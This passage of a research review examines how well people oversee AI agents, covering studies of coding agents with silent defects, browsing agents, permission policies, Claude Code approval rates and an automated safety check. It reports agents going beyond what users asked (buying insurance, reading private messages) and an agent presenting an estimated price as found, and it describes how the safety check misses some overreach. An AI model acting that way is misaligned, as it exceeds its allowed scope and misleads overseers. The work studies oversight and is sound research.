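| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

Participants nearly always checked something, but often the wrong thing. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Asking the agent to "check" its code might not reveal this error, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

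In 31 of the 71 tasks, participants never made a check aimed at the requirements, though they fixed the defect in two of these anyway. In another 14, they made such a check but still didn't fix the defect. So participants missed most of the unfixed defects when choosing what to examine, and a good prediction should help with that choice. For example, someone who expects the agent to mishandle refunds will probably test a refund.

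But Dissanayake and colleagues did not ask participants to predict where the agent would go wrong. Someone might also choose the right test by reading the requirements carefully, without knowing anything about the agent. Better programmers found more defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

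Participants' confidence ratings were almost useless for identifying defects they had left unfixed. On a 1-to-5 scale, their confidence averaged 4.17 on silent-defect tasks before feedback and 4.09 afterwards, while the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed or failed to fix the defect.

The improvement after feedback is encouraging, but the feedback may not have caused it. Participants had also had more practice, at least one had begun to suspect that the tasks contained traps, and there was no comparison group that continued without feedback. With differences between tasks taken into account, participants were significantly better at recognising and fixing defects in the second half, but the increase in well-aimed checks could have been due to chance.

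*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of errors in web research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company using an agent that browses websites. In one task from the first study, the agent had to compare the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those participants noticed.

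In the second study, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. When the agent did something they would not have done, some participants took this as a reason to check. Checking unexpected steps is a sensible way to notice odd behaviour, but an agent can follow the expected steps and still misread a price.

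For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants each judged whether four answers were correct with the new display and four with an ordinary one. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the ordinary one (3.6).

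Participants who correctly rejected an answer took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. But they were judging finished runs, so the study did not test whether anyone could have stopped the agent in time.

### Stepping in during a run

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people supervising a live agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes that favour the company. The supervisors could watch the agent, take over and hand control back. They usually stepped in at the first sign of unexpected behaviour, for instance when the agent did not scroll through the terms and conditions. Otherwise they tended to accept its choices.

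Supervising an agent gave people some protection from manipulation. With pre-ticked boxes, 80% of people supervising the agent avoided the manipulation, compared with 33% of people doing the task themselves. The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 types of manipulation, but its results table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Supervisors also paid less attention to the rest of the page. Some looked only at the product the agent had picked.

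These supervisors relied on surprise to notice problems, which works only if harmful behaviour is surprising. Supervisors did worse than people working alone when a site demanded an unnecessary registration, and some participants regarded such demands as normal. A developer who predicts an agent well will be surprised less often, so they have to ask whether the behaviour they expect would be harmful. A developer who knows that the agent deletes unreferenced files will still miss the harm if they forget that the nightly script needs one of those files.

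*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions when people supervised it through a plan, but these participants had less of an advantage in correcting such actions once they were visible. This fits the idea that foresight helps most when overseers can act on it before the run. However, the comparison did not isolate the effect of prediction, because a plan also changes what the agent does.

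Setting rules beforehand does not always help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For a third group, an AI model decided which actions needed approval.

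The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, and those who reviewed every action blocked about 60%. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. That approval rate looks worse because people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts, but the 40% figure includes the actions their rules blocked automatically.

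Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Some of the unrequested actions were helpful, so the result has less to do with harm than it may seem. All 31 rule-setters who saw a request to call the airport and confirm a flight approved it. Yan also assigned all of the last recruits to the rule-setting group, so assignment was not fully random.

Participants in Yan's study rated how predictable the assistant was, and their ratings did not differ reliably between groups. But none of the five studies tested how well people could predict the agent. They show where oversight fails, but not whether the people who predicted best also caught the most errors.

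### What users of one coding agent do

Anthropic has published data on how people use Claude Code. The company has a commercial interest in people letting its own product work with fewer interruptions, but nobody outside the company has comparable records of these users.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

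Anthropic suggests that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps because they have learned when to worry. If so, they are making the kind of prediction that the review example requires.

Habit could also explain the rise in automatic approval, since people may get tired of prompts. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which take longer and offer more occasions to interrupt. And the people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, rather than becoming more willing through experience.

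Anthropic had its own model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Only some interruptions, then, look like attempts to stop a mistake, so the reasons don't show whether experienced users have better judgement. To find out, researchers would need to know how often these users interrupt just before a harmful action and how often they fail to stop one.

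Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic suspects that many people approve without reading. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what users want.

The approval rate alone can't show whether predicting an agent better leads to better oversight. If 97 of every 100 proposed actions are harmless, a perfect overseer will approve 97% of them, only three points less than an overseer who approves everything.

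Anthropic provides stronger evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The automated check used in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

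The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting real files. People who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw the command early, for example by working faster. Still, the test had a known right answer, so it is much better evidence of poor checking than the 97% figure. It also tests recognition without foresight, since the testers had no warning of which prompt deserved attention.

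In a separate test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, the automated check missed 17%. In these misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user overseeing the agent may be able to catch such errors because they know what they agreed to, just as the developer knows about the nightly script. Anthropic accepts that the check does not replace careful human review of important systems.

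People seem to treat plans differently from permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of these rejections are probably requests for changes, not attempts to prevent harm. But a plan shows many intended actions at once, so users can object while it is still easy to do so. This only helps if they don't simply trust the plan, as some developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* did.

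### Could a predictable agent make people careless?

Someone who always knows what an agent will do may stop watching it. If so, making agents more predictable could weaken the oversight it was meant to improve.

This worry goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises her argument that operators lose their skills and their awareness of the situation as an automated system does more, which leaves them least prepared to take over when they are most needed. The paper argues that using AI agents for long periods likewise weakens the abilities that overseers rely on.

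Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested a related idea by pooling the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. They found that a higher degree of automation tended to improve performance while the system worked, but to make people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was most likely when the automation chose actions, as AI agents do, rather than only analysing information.

These experiments compared automation by how much it did, not by how well people could predict it. An agent that restructures a whole project does a great deal and can be hard to predict, while a system that does very little can be easy to predict. The meta-analysis therefore gives good reason to worry about handing work to agents, but only indirect reason to worry about how predictable they are.

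Some evidence suggests that successes make overseers less careful. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task since the failure. The second figure comes from just six people, and seeing a failure made no overall difference to how many later defects participants fixed. The testers' declining refusal rate is consistent with this pattern, although fatigue could also explain it. Pilots' own reports of trust and complacency were also inconclusive.

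The effect on oversight depends on which part of an agent's behaviour people can predict. People have little reason to check an agent they expect always to succeed, but knowing where it tends to fail gives them a reason to check there. In the review example, the ranked list contains six times as many harmful actions as a random selection, so the overseer would still catch more by using the ranking unless carelessness made them less than a sixth as likely to recognise a harmful action. For comparison, the paid testers' refusal rate fell to a little under a third of its early level.

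That calculation assumes the agent keeps failing in the same places. An overseer who reviews only the expected failures will miss a new kind of failure, such as one introduced by an update. The overseer could use two of the ten reviews to check randomly chosen actions. Those two reviews would rarely catch a failure in a single run, but over many runs they would show whether the ranking had stopped working.

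Practice might protect the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that organisations preserve expertise, rotate overseers to protect their attention, and train them to notice fatigue. Developers could do some tasks without the agent, or predict its next step before seeing it. In the study of silent defects, better programmers found more defects but frequent users of agents did not, so practice at programming may matter more than practice at delegating. This is only a correlation, because nobody in the study was assigned to practise.

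An organisation could also plant test errors among an agent's requests, as in the experiment with paid testers, where approving the dangerous command did not run it. Overseers would then see problems more often than they otherwise would, and the organisation would learn how many they catch. But if the effect of seeing a failure fades after one successful task, occasional test errors will not keep people alert. Frequent test errors would take up overseers' time and might teach them to look for planted errors instead of the agent's own. Test errors would work best if they resembled mistakes the agent is likely to make.

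### The missing experiment

The strongest causal evidence that prediction helps people act comes from systems simpler than AI agents. People did worse when Bansal and colleagues changed which cases an AI adviser got wrong, and better when Fisac and colleagues made a robot's route easier to anticipate. But people in the first study only accepted or rejected advice, and those in the second were not trying to prevent harm.

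The experiments on agents support narrower causal claims. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied the order of displays and tasks, so they could attribute changes in speed and confidence to the new display, although they tested only 12 people. Most of the other links are correlations. People who spent longer on a task found more silent defects, but they may have spent longer because fixing defects takes time. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically, but the company cannot determine why from its records.

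A direct experiment would compare two agents that make the same number of equally harmful mistakes. One agent's mistakes would follow a learnable pattern, such as deleting files with "old" in their names, and the other's would be random. Each overseer would first watch several runs of one agent. In later runs, researchers would pause at some steps to ask the overseer what the agent will do next, and at other steps measure whether the overseer stops a harmful action in time. They would also have to count false alarms and time spent, since an overseer can prevent all harm by refusing every action.

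If people predicted the patterned agent better and stopped more of its harmful actions, that would be good evidence for the whole chain from prediction to intervention. If they predicted it better but stopped no more, the problem would lie in looking, recognising or intervening. Researchers would need roughly 90 people for each agent to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of harmful actions stopped, if each person met one harmful action. Testing for complacency would take longer, because the overseers would have to work with the agent for days or weeks, until its good behaviour became routine.
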